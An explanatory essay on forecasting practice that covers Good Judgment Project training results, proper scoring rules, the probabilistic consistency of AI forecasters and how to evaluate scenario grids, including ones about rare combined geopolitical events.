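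Each training module took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. It also taught them to keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from adding up to more than 100%, the error that Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises had produced in experts. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

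The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. In its original form, it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table averages the scores Mellers and colleagues report for the three ways of working, on questions that stayed open at least a month.

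| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training but less accurate than those with probability training. The benefit of scenario training came mostly in the first week. This may be because imagining alternatives helps most when there is little news to go on, but it could also be chance.

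It is uncertain whether scenario training or probability training improves forecasts more. When the project later examined 384 first-year forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, a difference too small to matter. The project then merged the two modules, so their effects could not be compared in later years. The merged training improved scores by 6% to 12% a year.

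This is good evidence that a short lesson in scenario thinking makes people somewhat more accurate, at least if it includes a warning about probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It is much weaker evidence for scenario sets about AI in 2030, because nobody in the experiment filled in a grid and the questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reports that, of all the principles in the later training, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. A forecaster with a grid can apply that principle by asking, for example, how often past rivals signed arms agreements while their relations were severely strained.

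### Are scenario sets useful for planning?

Page and colleagues suggest that Foretell's method could help governments by showing analysts exactly where they disagree and by warning them to reconsider a strategy when many metrics change at once. Both benefits are plausible, but the project's published results measure only accuracy.

Shell's scenarios anticipated the 1973 oil crisis well but changed fewer decisions than they could have, which shows why usefulness needs to be tested separately from accuracy.

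A fair test would be to give half of a group of policy teams a scenario set and the other half a single forecast of the same length, then have all the teams play through a crisis that neither document described. If the teams with scenarios reacted faster or made fewer serious mistakes, the set would be useful even if none of its scenarios ever came true. Asking officials whether they found the scenarios helpful is a poor substitute, because people can enjoy an exercise without making better decisions afterwards.

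### Do answers about combinations fit together?

Forecasters who use a grid have to assign probabilities to combinations of outcomes, and those probabilities have to be consistent with one another. People often break the conjunction rule by rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. AI systems also give inconsistent answers, although they are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on single questions.

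The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a large set of yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots over the same season. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

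A forecaster's probabilities can also contradict each other when outcomes are combined, which these comparisons don't detect. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's return would fall within various ranges. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance of a modest fall, a 38.33% chance of a modest rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone who bet against these numbers could make a profit whatever happened. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the size of the guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the probabilities are.

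Andrews and Sarkar then added questions about two stocks at once, such as the chance that both would rise. For the most consistent model, this more than doubled the guaranteed profit from the basic test. Filling in a scenario grid also requires estimating the chance of combined outcomes, so an AI system may give inconsistent answers there too. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the models' answers about ten times less consistent.

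Models with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate. But a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a similar link between consistency and accuracy among older models, especially strong for questions about conditional probabilities. However, forcing a model's answers to agree with one another did not improve its forecasts.

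Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). For each question, they generated related ones, including sets of questions about outcomes where exactly one had to happen, as in a scenario grid. An AI forecaster answered each question separately. A second model then read both the answers and the reasoning behind them, and revised the probabilities.

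| Method | Change in Brier score (a fall is better) |
|---|---|
| Revise the answers using the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% |
| Revise the answers without the reasoning | −2.7% |

Forecasters whose scenario probabilities add up to 130% should revisit their reasons before dividing everything by 1.3, because rescaling makes the numbers consistent but keeps most of the errors. Yuan and colleagues scored accuracy only on the original questions, though, so they showed that thinking about related outcomes improves a single forecast, but not that it makes the probabilities of the combinations more accurate.

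Splitting up a question can also help. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it worked through subquestions first. This is encouraging for scenario builders, who also divide a big question into smaller ones, but the test questions resolved within about three months.

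### How to score a scenario set

Asking which scenario came closest is a poor test because it rewards vague scenarios that resemble many futures. A better test uses a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they really believe. The rule should cover every combination in the grid. If $p_i$ is the probability of combination $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the combination that happens and 0 for the others, the Brier score is:

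$$\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

The logarithmic score is $-\ln p_k$, where $k$ is the combination that happens. Lower is better for both.

The forecaster should then compare the grid's score with that of a simpler forecast that uses the same marginal probabilities but treats the variables as independent. If the grid does no better, its joint probabilities have not improved on three separate forecasts of rivalry, crises and alliances. The table shows this comparison for the invented example, using the splitting chain, in which severe rivalry makes a crisis more likely and crises divide allies.

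| What happens | Brier: independence | Brier: splitting chain | Log: independence | Log: splitting chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stresses | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| Severe rivalry only | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| All three stresses | 1.14 | 1.05 | 3.51 | 2.44 |

If all three stresses occur, the splitting chain's higher probability for them (8.75% against 3%) improves its Brier score only slightly but its logarithmic score a lot. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasters who care about rare disasters. Planners who discard a combination by giving it a probability of zero get an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens. They can avoid this by including an "other" scenario with a small probability.

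One set is not enough to show which forecast is better. If only severe rivalry occurs, the independence forecast scores better even if the splitting chain is true. Differences in the logarithmic score add up across sets, and a total difference of 3 means the evidence favours one forecast by about 20 to 1. If the splitting chain were true, its average advantage would be about 0.106 per set, so it would take about 28 sets to reach a difference of 3. Bosse and colleagues point out that single questions have the same problem, because each one produces only one outcome. Telling a correct 70% forecast from a 60% one would take about 140 questions by the same standard.

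The sets also need to be fairly independent. Ten sets about US-China relations in the same year would mostly depend on the same events. Forecasters could instead build small sets about many countries and topics, with results due within months. AI makes this practical. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 1,499 questions, and they estimate that about 96% were clear enough to resolve. Success on these sets would show that a method handles dependence between variables well over a few months, but its forecasts for 2030 could still be poor.

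To test whether a scenario set improves the forecast that matters, such as the chance of an open race, researchers could randomly assign some forecasters to use one and the rest to answer directly. They could then compare the two groups' scores over many outcomes. Scoring the combinations of stress variables does not test this.

### Combinations that almost never happen

Forecasts of rare combinations are the hardest to score. With 30 independent sets like the one in the example, the chance of never seeing all three stresses together is 40% if their joint probability is 3%, and 6% if it is 8.75%. Never seeing them together would therefore be fair evidence for the lower figure. But for rarer combinations, the chance of never seeing one is 97% if its probability is 0.1%, and 74% if it is 1%, so its absence from 30 sets would do very little to distinguish between those probabilities.

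When a rare event happens, good forecasters can score badly. In 2011, Mellers and colleagues asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, about the normal rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, though trained teams did better overall.

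Forecasters can get some feedback without waiting for all three stresses to occur together. Pairs of stresses are more common, so forecasters can check how often crises coincide with severe rivalry, or how often allies split during a crisis. They can also check whether their forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks for forecasts that resolve in 2028. These methods can expose a bad forecast of a rare combination, but forecasts of 0.1% and 1% may both pass. A government that would spend very different amounts on those two risks has to choose between the forecasts by judging the reasons behind them.
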